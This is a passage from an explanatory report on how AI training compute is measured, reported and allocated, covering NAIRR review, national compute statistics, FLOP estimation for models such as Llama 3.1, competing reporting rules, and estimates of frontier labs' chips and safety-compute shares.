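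Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, proposed adding a safety check to this process. They wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, before NAIRR existed. Like Sastry and colleagues two years later, they treated training compute as a rough guide to capability, and argued that more capable models can do more good and more harm. They thought judging a project by its intended use was insufficient because uses are hard to predict. Software for finding drugs, for example, could also help somebody design a toxic substance.

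Under the proposal, a project with little compute would describe its plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would spot-check whether the work matched the description. A large project would follow the risk management framework that NIST was then preparing, go through a longer review, and agree on a policy for publishing the model. NAIRR could also require outside audits or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Another option was to give a few dozen researchers early access and pay them for any flaws they found.

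They suggested setting the tiers as fractions of the compute used to train the most advanced models, with different levels for different fields. A leading model of protein structure, for instance, takes much less compute than a leading language model.

Awards are in hours, though, so someone would have to convert them to operations. Fifty thousand hours on H100s at an MFU of 40% come to about 7 × 10^22 operations. The older A100 would perform roughly a third as many in the same time, so two awards of equal hours could belong in different tiers. NAIRR also lets a researcher hold several projects at once, so a team could stay in a low tier by splitting its work unless NAIRR added its awards together. Awards of access to a company's model would need a separate rule, because the model runs on the provider's chips.

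NAIRR's review criteria do not include this check, at least not in the form proposed. The six criteria that Michael and Middelkoop list cover fit with the programme's aims, readiness, feasibility, need, experience and the resource estimate. None covers the harm the resulting model could do. This may matter little at the current size of awards, since NAIRR projects are tiny compared with the training runs of leading companies. The case for the proposal gets stronger as public machines grow, and adding a question to an existing form is cheaper than creating a new regulator.

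### Counting a whole country's compute

Most AI compute belongs to companies that never apply to a public programme. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compiles comparable statistics, has been trying to help governments measure the compute they have. Its *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warned that many countries had written AI strategies without assessing whether they had the compute to carry them out. Ordinary statistics were little help with this because they rarely separate AI hardware from other computers.

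In 2025 the OECD published *Measuring Domestic Public Cloud Compute Availability for Artificial Intelligence*, which gives a method for one part of the problem. Cloud companies list the places where customers can rent machines, called cloud regions, and the types of chip on offer in each. An analyst can use these lists to record which countries have regions with AI chips and how advanced the chips are. The method needs no cooperation from the companies, and anyone can repeat it.

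The lists don't give the number of chips, however, so a region with 500 would count the same as one with 50,000 of the same type. The method also leaves out public supercomputers and clusters that companies build for themselves, where a good deal of AI training happens. It records where chips are but not who uses them, so the host country's score would be the same even if a foreign developer had rented every chip in a region. The results are useful for finding countries with no local AI cloud, but they are a poor guide to how much AI development a country could support.

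### Idle centres in China, subsidised chips in India

China's government wants to pool computing capacity across the country. A programme that began in 2022, usually called "East Data, West Computing", encourages data centres in western provinces with cheap energy to serve customers in the east. In May 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan to connect public computing centres under common standards by 2028. The plan includes standard identifiers for computing resources, so that customers can find and buy capacity wherever it is. To work well, such a network needs an up-to-date record of each centre's free capacity, which the OECD's method is not designed to provide.

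One reason for the plan is that many centres have too few customers. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese data centres were running at about 20 to 30% of capacity. A few months earlier, MIT Technology Review had cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. The magazine described local governments and inexperienced investors rushing to build centres, some of them far from users and poorly suited to inference.

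The two figures roughly agree, but they are press estimates and may not measure the same thing. As with xAI's 11%, a low figure could mean that chips are unused or that chips in use run slowly. A centre can sell only the unused chips to new customers. The government's decision to build a market for surplus capacity suggests that unused chips are a large part of the problem.

India's government helps pay for access to chips that private companies own. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, cloud companies offer chips at agreed hourly prices and the government covers up to 40% of the cost for approved users. In public, the government mostly reports how many chips the companies have offered, which was more than 38,000 by late 2025. It also names some recipients. Sarvam, a start-up building language models for India, received 4,096 H100s for six months, which would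 be about 18 million GPU-hours if it kept all of them for the whole period.

### Reporting as a condition of access

Of these programmes, India's is the closest to what a regulator of private firms would face, because companies own the chips. The government still has leverage over them because it pays part of each bill and can refuse to pay for undocumented hours. NAIRR and EuroHPC have similar leverage over their users. Researchers must say what the compute is for to get any, and programmes can make new awards depend on reports from earlier ones.

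A developer that trains models on its own chips, or on chips it rents at the market price, does not have to apply for computing time. A regulator would need a law, enforced with penalties, to obtain the information that public computing centres collect. On a public machine, the researcher states the purpose and the computing centre counts the hours, so the two independent records can be compared. A company with its own cluster produces both records, so a wrong label could appear in the plan, the log and the final report without anyone outside the company noticing. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider at least has a separate count of the hours.

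Public programmes have been able to demand good records for years, yet many still publish awards in node-hours and call a contribution "utilized" because someone has used it. A law that only required companies to report their "compute use" would probably produce similar figures. To get more useful ones, it would have to specify the unit, the type of chip, and whether the hours were requested, assigned or active.

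## How does a usage log become a figure in a report?

A scheduler's log records chip-hours, but most rules on AI models, and most research comparing them, use the total number of operations used to train each model. A developer can convert chip-hours to operations by multiplying them by the number of operations the chips performed per hour. It can also calculate the total without the log, from the size of the model and its training data. Both calculations are short, but it is hard to find the right inputs and decide which work to count toward the model's total.

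The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include both formulas, because some duties under the EU's AI Act depend on a model's training compute.

### Counting from the model

For a dense language model, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Text that the model sees several times counts each time. One model among the European Commission's examples went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

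The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, so the total is 2 + 4, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains.

Some models, called "mixtures of experts", use only part of their parameters for each token. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses 13 billion per token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using 400 billion in the formula would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about thirty times too high.

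The formula also miscounts some layers. It leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another, and this computation grows with the length of the text. It includes the lookup tables that turn tokens into numbers, although these involve almost no arithmetic. For the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, Epoch AI adds up the layers one by one and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula gives about 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP, mainly because lookup tables hold almost 30% of that small model's parameters. In a very large model they hold a tiny share, and leaving out attention causes the larger error.

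The Commission limits the formula to models with far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in their context, which is the text they can process at once. This excludes almost no models, because even for a context of 131,072 tokens the threshold is only about 11,000 parameters, and the models in question have billions. The condition was probably meant to apply to the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), as it does in the scaling-law paper the Commission cites.

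### Counting from the chips

The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, meaning the operations achieved as a fraction of the peak, averaged over the whole of L. A log supplies N × L directly, as GPU-hours multiplied by 3,600. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

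H, the chip's peak speed, depends on the number format. NVIDIA lists the H100's 16-bit peak as 989 teraFLOP/s, half its 8-bit peak, so confusing the two doubles or halves the result.

U is harder to find because job logs rarely contain it, and Nvidia's standard utilisation reading can't be used in its place. Outsiders often use a figure from similar runs, and Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50%. The developer of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, disclosed only that training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI guessed the number format, assumed 30% utilisation and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Assuming 50% would have given 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI prefers to calculate the total from the model's details when it has them.

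### Llama 3.1 405B, both ways

Meta has published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model to try both methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's paper on it, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This agrees with the total in the paper. For the hardware method, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours, and the paper reports an MFU of 38 to 43% in the 16-bit format, depending on the stage of training. At 40%:

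(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Readers can easily take the wrong inputs from these documents. The technology site Notebookcheck gave 39.3 million hours and 16.55 trillion tokens for this model. The hours are the total for three Llama 3.1 models. The token count is the one Meta's scaling law suggested for a model of 402 billion parameters, before the company settled on 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Using 39.3 million hours would raise the hardware estimate to 5.6 × 10^25.

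Even with the right inputs, the hardware estimate is 16% higher than the other estimate. This is most likely because the MFU figures cover only normal training, while the hours probably also include time lost to crashes and restarts. If a tenth of the hours produced nothing, which would roughly fit Meta's effective training time of more than 90%, average utilisation over all the hours was 36%, and the estimate falls to just under 4.0 × 10^25.

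Attention may account for the rest. NVIDIA's benchmarking guide for this model counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the formula gives. At that rate, 15.6 trillion tokens would take 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also used about 800 billion tokens to train the model on longer texts, up to 131,072 tokens, for which attention takes much more computation. The paper doesn't make clear whether these tokens are part of the 15.6 trillion. It is also unclear whether the GPU-hours include fine-tuning. NVIDIA's copy of the model card lists fine-tuning as running on Meta's production infrastructure but doesn't settle the question.

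These corrections add up to more than the difference between the two estimates, so the estimates are compatible. The true number of operations was probably around 4 × 10^25.

### Utilisation near a threshold

For Llama 3.1 405B, the gap makes no legal difference in the EU, where the strictest duties begin at 10^25 FLOP. The smaller Llama 3.1 70B is closer to that threshold. Meta's model card lists 7.0 million H100-hours for it, which works out to 9.97 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, just below the threshold, and 1.02 × 10^25 at 41%, just above. The MFU figures in Meta's paper are for the 405B model, so applying them to the 70B model is a guess. An estimate from the 70B model's parameter count and 15 trillion training tokens gives about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would imply an average utilisation of only 25%.

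An assumed utilisation can be much less accurate for small models. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as one sign that a model is general-purpose, and supports that threshold with eight unnamed examples in its guidelines. The last is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The description fits Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which *UberWeb* calculates 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP from 9 trillion tokens. If they are the same model, the two estimates differ by a factor of twelve and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Utilisation would then have been about 4%, unless many of the hours went to something other than ordinary training.

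Leaving out utilisation also causes errors. *Measuring Training Compute*, a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the hardware method as chip-days multiplied by peak speed. Taken literally, this gives 1.1 × 10^26 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost three times Meta's own figure and above the 10^26 at which some US rules start. The method is too crude for a final report but useful as a first check, because a model that falls below a threshold even at peak speed needs no finer calculation.

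The Commission lets providers choose any method if they document their assumptions and the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For the 70B model, reports of 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.02 × 10^25 could both meet that standard if the true value were 7.5 × 10^24, although only the second would exceed the threshold. A regulator would need to see the hours, the peak speed and the source of the utilisation figure to decide between them.

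### Which work belongs to the model?

Someone has to decide which computation to count before either formula can be used. A developer's log will also contain abandoned runs, experiments, tests and jobs that generated training data. The Forum's brief, the Commission's guidelines and the seven principles of Casper and colleagues differ on how much of this to count. Casper and colleagues criticise the Forum's approach for leaving loopholes.

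The first of the seven principles is to count everything a developer spends on a project. The next two exempt open resources that already existed and work done only to reduce risks to society. The remaining four are to allow reasonable estimates, require an itemised, auditable report, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update the rules regularly.

| Work or rule | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
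|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned versions of a model | Leave out | Count | Leave out if only people learnt from them |
| Generating text to train on | No specific rule | Count | Count, unless the text is public |
| Training a "teacher" model | Apparently leave out | Count | Leave out |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Count | Leave out |
| Training that only makes the model safer | No exemption | Leave out | Count |
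| An open model used as a starting point | No specific rule | Mostly leave out | Count |
| Accuracy | Simplifications may change the total by less than 5% | Reasonable, documented estimates | Within 30% |

The Forum leaves out abandoned runs because the final model contains nothing from them. Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several versions and keep the best, so the rejected versions were part of making the chosen one. Suppose a company trains five versions with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each and releases one. It would report 4 × 10^24 FLOP under the Forum's rule and 2 × 10^25 FLOP under Casper and colleagues' rule, which is above the EU threshold.

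The Forum's rule favours companies that can afford many attempts, as its own members can. But a model chosen from five is unlikely to be as capable as one that received all 2 × 10^25 operations in a single run. The Forum's figure is probably the better guide if the threshold is meant to approximate what a model can do, though the larger figure better measures what the project consumed.

The Commission similarly excludes research that contributes only knowledge, such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Some needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, so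 the exclusion covers a growing amount of compute.

To leave out abandoned branches under the hardware method, a developer has to find them in its log among all the other cancelled jobs. Counting from the model avoids this, because D includes only the tokens that led to the final version.

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which here means text that other models have written. If that text isn't public, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the text the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts.

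A report that covered only the training, and not the generation of samples, could miss more than three quarters of the compute. For example, if the generating model is the same size as the one in training and all the samples are equally long, generating 100 samples takes 200 units of compute, because generating text needs only forward passes, at 2 operations per parameter per token. Training on ten samples takes 6 units each, or 60. The hardware method needs a separate utilisation figure for generating text, usually a lower one, or it overstates the total.

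The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other text on the web. A company might be able to exploit this exemption by publishing the data it generates and no longer counting it, but this would also give the data to its competitors.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer, DeepSeek, reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training the model's teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Casper and colleagues call the figure misleading and warn that a reporting standard with the same omission would encourage developers to move work into whatever the rules exempt.

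Meta used its 405B Llama model as a teacher to improve its smaller models after their main training. Adding the teacher's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to the 70B model's 6.3 × 10^24 would make the 70B model's total seven times larger. That seems too much for help at a late stage, and if one teacher had ten students, its compute would appear in ten reports. But leaving the teacher out has a more serious drawback, because a developer could train an enormous model, keep it in-house, and release only students with small reported totals. The Commission excludes the teacher's training but counts the compute used to generate private text for the student.

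Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token, raising the total from 6 × P × D to 8 × P × D. Casper and colleagues, who oppose exemptions in general, object to leaving these operations out of the count. The Forum and the Commission have the stronger argument for leaving them out, because the repetition doesn't improve the model and counting it would mostly penalise developers whose chips have little memory. Meta trained Llama 3 on 8,192-token sequences without repeating calculations in this way.

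Casper and colleagues exempt safety work, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, from the compute count so that companies don't skip this work to stay below a threshold. They also want the developer to justify each exemption in writing, because a company might label ordinary training as safety work. The Commission leaves out evaluations and red-teaming but counts any training that changes the model's parameters, which would include fine-tuning for refusals.

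The two disagree more sharply about open models. A start-up that adapted Llama 3.1 405B would begin its count at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rule and at zero under Casper and colleagues' general rule, which spares small companies from documenting training that somebody else did. To stop a developer from releasing a half-finished model and then restarting its own count at zero, Casper and colleagues suggest including the compute used for anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months. They also accept that models already above a threshold may need a separate rule, because a modest amount of further training can change them substantially.

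One large training run can lead to many variants of a model, each fine-tuned for a different purpose. The Forum recommends reporting only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months. The developer could identify the best one from benchmarks or from its own overall assessment. This spares developers, and probably regulators, many nearly identical reports. But the best variant overall may not be the most dangerous one. A version fine-tuned on biology, for example, could have a lower average score and go unreported. Casper and colleagues don't propose a rule for variants, but suggest that regulators could apply requirements to developers or families of models instead of single models.

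The Forum's 5% tolerance in the table is for simplifications, such as ignoring the lookup tables, while the Commission's 30% is for the whole estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, the standard formula leaves out about 8% of the operations in NVIDIA's count, which would exceed the Forum's tolerance but fall within the Commission's.

Most of these disputes would matter less if developers followed Casper and colleagues' fifth principle and itemised their reports. With separate lines for the final run, abandoned versions, generated data and the teacher model, a reader could calculate the total under any of the three sets of rules. But developers have reasons to prefer reporting a single total, because itemising would take more staff time and reveal more about how they develop their models.

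### Compute figures in research papers

Researchers could also publish how much compute they use without a law requiring it. Jaime Sevilla and his co-authors argued for this in *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*. They checked the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three major AI conferences in 2021 and found that none stated its compute in unambiguous terms, such as FLOP.

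Proponents of reporting compute argue that a compute figure lets other researchers see what they would need to repeat an experiment. It also helps separate progress due to better algorithms from progress due to larger budgets, and shows who can still afford to train competitive models. Figures from many papers would help forecasters predict when new capabilities might appear, and regulators could base rules on them.

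Sevilla and his co-authors ask for the FLOP of the final training run and the number format. They don't accept the type of chip and the training time as a substitute, since a reader would still have to guess the utilisation. They write that including earlier experiments would be more rigorous but more difficult, so their main measure is about as narrow as the Forum's. They also want the makers of standard training software to build in an automatic count of operations, because they found that existing tools sometimes counted too many or too few.

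At the time of the article, the NeurIPS conference encouraged authors to report compute but usually required only a description of the hardware and training setup. In 2026, CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, required a compute reporting form with every submission. A separate committee reads the forms, which don't affect whether a paper is accepted. CVPR calls the scheme experimental, offers awards for efficiency and transparency, and says other conferences have similar programmes.

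The CVPR organisers require the form's hardware section but made parts of the rest optional, partly because authors had only three weeks' notice. According to the instructions on a completed CVPR (2026) form, authors who trained several times report the final model, so most of the compute behind a paper could go unrecorded.

Outsiders still have to guess how much compute went into some of the best-known commercial models. When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the hardware time, Epoch AI may estimate the compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, and uses it as an example of a "speculative" entry, which may be too high or too low by a factor of up to 31. Conference rules can't do much about this, because a company can release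 a model without submitting a paper.

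## Where does the compute of the leading AI companies go?

The leading AI companies publish little about how they divide their compute. Occasionally one gives a percentage for a single purpose, such as safety research. Outsiders estimate each company's total compute from figures for electricity, spending and data centres. These two kinds of evidence are hard to combine because each company chooses its own categories, and a percentage can be converted to an amount only if the total is known.

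### One week at Anthropic

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published some of its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. Safety work made up about 12% of the R&D that AI itself carried out. Examples of safety work include alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

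Some projects advance both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful to customers. Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced both equally, which is why it calls the figures conservative. If 10% of R&D compute had gone to such projects, splitting it evenly between the two categories would have raised the safety share from 6% to 11%.

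In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, because they want a definition that still works if companies reframe their activities to avoid the "capabilities" label. Even with such a rule, someone has to judge whether a project serves capabilities and safety equally or mostly serves safety.

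It would help to know how much of Anthropic's R&D compute AI directed. The company has published a related figure, reporting that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D in August, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them, Claude investigated how much AI had contributed to each group, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The 26% is a share of the work rather than of compute, and a task that takes a person a week may need very little compute.

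If safety received 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D but only 6% of all R&D compute, then AI-driven R&D used at most about half of the total. Safety's share of the compute for R&D led by people would then have been below 6%, possibly because people still lead the largest training runs, which would count mainly as capability work.

One week is also a short measurement period. Suppose a training run using half of Anthropic's R&D compute ended, and the company moved those chips to serving customers. The safety share of R&D compute would double from 6% to 12% without any additional safety work.

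The percentages leave out how much compute Anthropic used in total and how much went to customers. They are also a poor measure of how seriously the company takes safety. According to Infobae, Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models. For example, a team that reads a model's answers and designs tests might do valuable work with very few chips.

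Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these. It expects the figures to change if developers coordinate to slow AI progress.

### Three versions of the same percentages

News reports disagreed about what the 6% and 12% were shares of. The Israeli business newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, gave the same explanation as Reuters and Infobae. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gave the 12% as the share of R&D compute that AI-driven R&D used.

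These versions would mean quite different things at a company with 2,000 identical chips, half of them used for R&D:

| Account | What the percentages would mean |
|---|---|
| The Business Times | 60 chips do safety work. Of the chips used for AI-driven R&D, 12% do safety work. |
| EconoTimes | 60 chips do safety work, and 120 chips do AI-driven R&D. |
| Ghaffary | Between 120 and 240 chips do safety monitoring. |

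The first version is most likely correct, since three separate outlets agree on it. Bloomberg may have mixed up the compute figures with the monitoring of AI agents, which Anthropic described in the same post. Monitoring agents is narrower than safety research, and "computing resources" could include the chips that serve customers.

The EconoTimes version is probably a misreading, but the quantity it describes would be useful to know. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's examples of how to use such measurements included limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. Nobody could check that limit from the safety share alone. Proposals for regular disclosure, such as *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), would have companies report compute by category.

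### OpenAI's research majority and its 20% pledge

In February 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that "long-term, foundational research" accounted for the majority of the company's compute and investment. He was responding to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), in which ten current and former employees described a shift of resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers apply to senior executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models often had requests refused or received too little to test their ideas.

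Both accounts could be true. If "long-term research" includes work on better language models, OpenAI could cut most of its projects unrelated to them and still spend most of its compute on long-term research. If the term covers only work not meant for a near-term product, the claim is harder to believe, because Epoch AI estimates that R&D of every kind took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute each project used, or at least define "long-term research".

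In 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing resources the company had at the time. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told the magazine that the company never kept the promise and that its leadership repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs. The sources are unnamed but agree with one another. A published record of the team's GPU-hours could have confirmed or refuted their account.

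The promise would also have mattered less as OpenAI grew. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. If it had no more than that when it made the promise, 20% was at most about 21,000, which would have been 1.2% of its compute at the end of 2025.

For comparison, Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate, and spent most of its compute budget that year on research and training. If R&D still took at least half of its compute in July 2026, and the total had not shrunk, 6% of R&D compute was at least about 36,000 H100-equivalents. That is probably more than OpenAI promised its safety team in 2023.

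A company could count the compute used to monitor AI agents either as safety work or as part of the work being monitored. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If a research agent uses 100 units of compute and its monitor uses 20, a company using the first method could report that a sixth of the total went to safety, even if the agent worked only on improving the next model. With the second method, it could report no safety compute. Readers would need to know which method a company used before comparing its safety share with another company's.

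### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, a public dataset launched in September 2026, converts such figures into H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment, and a 10% chance that it covers the whole building. Epoch AI also allows for rounding and errors in the figure. After these adjustments, its central estimate is 1.95 gigawatts of computing equipment.

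Epoch AI then has to guess which chips used that power. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts per chip but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a fleet of only GB200s would come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, allowing half a quarter to two quarters for installation. On that assumption, by the end of 2025 OpenAI had roughly three chips of the H100's generation for every two newer ones.

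The inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI (2026) repeats the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. It reports the middle result and a 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. For OpenAI, the middle result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval depends on the assumptions used in the calculation. For example, if OpenAI received new chips earlier than Nvidia's average customer, the whole estimate would be too low.

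Spending provides a partial check on the estimates based on power capacity. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Using market prices for chip time, Epoch AI converts this to 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity for the end of each year. The spending method requires inferring year-end capacity from a full year's spending.

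The spending method is the main one available for Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing that year and $6.8 billion the next. Epoch AI infers that by the end of 2024 it was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year. At an assumed $1.95 for an hour of one H100-equivalent, and with 8,760 hours in a year:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

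The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000.

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 relies mostly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have had reasons to understate a rival's capacity, so Epoch AI's model allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The memo's figure would give Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, measured by power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing during the year. This gap may exist because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, or accounted for its spending differently.

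Evidence from Amazon's data centres supports the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon campuses probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, in addition to the chips it rented elsewhere.

| Developer | Central estimate, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Its own figures for electrical power |
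| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Google's chips and a rough guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | A rival's estimate, spending and known data centres |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | Known data centres |

The intervals around the estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more compute. SpaceXAI was probably fifth, but its interval overlaps with Meta's.

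Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That half includes chips rented to other companies and business customers' use of Google's own Gemini models. The other half includes DeepMind, recommendation systems and other internal uses. If Gemini use within Google Cloud is counted as DeepMind's, DeepMind's share of Google's total would exceed half only if that use were larger than all the internal uses outside DeepMind. Epoch AI guesses that it was smaller.

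Outside analysts estimated that frontier AI and recommendation systems each used about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025. Later that year Meta made frontier AI a higher priority and began renting chips from cloud companies, so the estimate was out of date within months.

AI companies can also rent capacity to competitors. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. Colossus 1 alone made up nearly half of SpaceXAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what it spent on cloud computing in 2025.

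Financial filings may eventually replace some of the leaks. In October 2026, thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. Companies must report R&D costs in such filings, but they don't have to separate safety research from other research. Nvidia's annual report mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" whose cloud purchases contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

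### OpenAI's share of the world total

In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used around 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. It called the estimates in the article more tentative than its standard data.

The range comes mainly from uncertainty about how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still in transit or waiting to be installed. If chips took three months to go from sale to use, about 16 million were operating, and OpenAI's 1.7 million were 11% of them. If they took six months, about 12 million were operating, and OpenAI had 14%.

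The estimate of OpenAI's own compute is also uncertain. Dividing the bottom of its 90% interval by 16 million gives 8%, and dividing the top by 12 million gives 18%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the share could fall outside 10 to 15%. Epoch AI thinks that counting the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models could add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%.

The article also concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's later central estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million, so the conclusion depends on how quickly data centres install their chips. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it said "within weeks", which favours the 38% figure. But Nvidia sometimes records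 a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, so the full delay may be longer.

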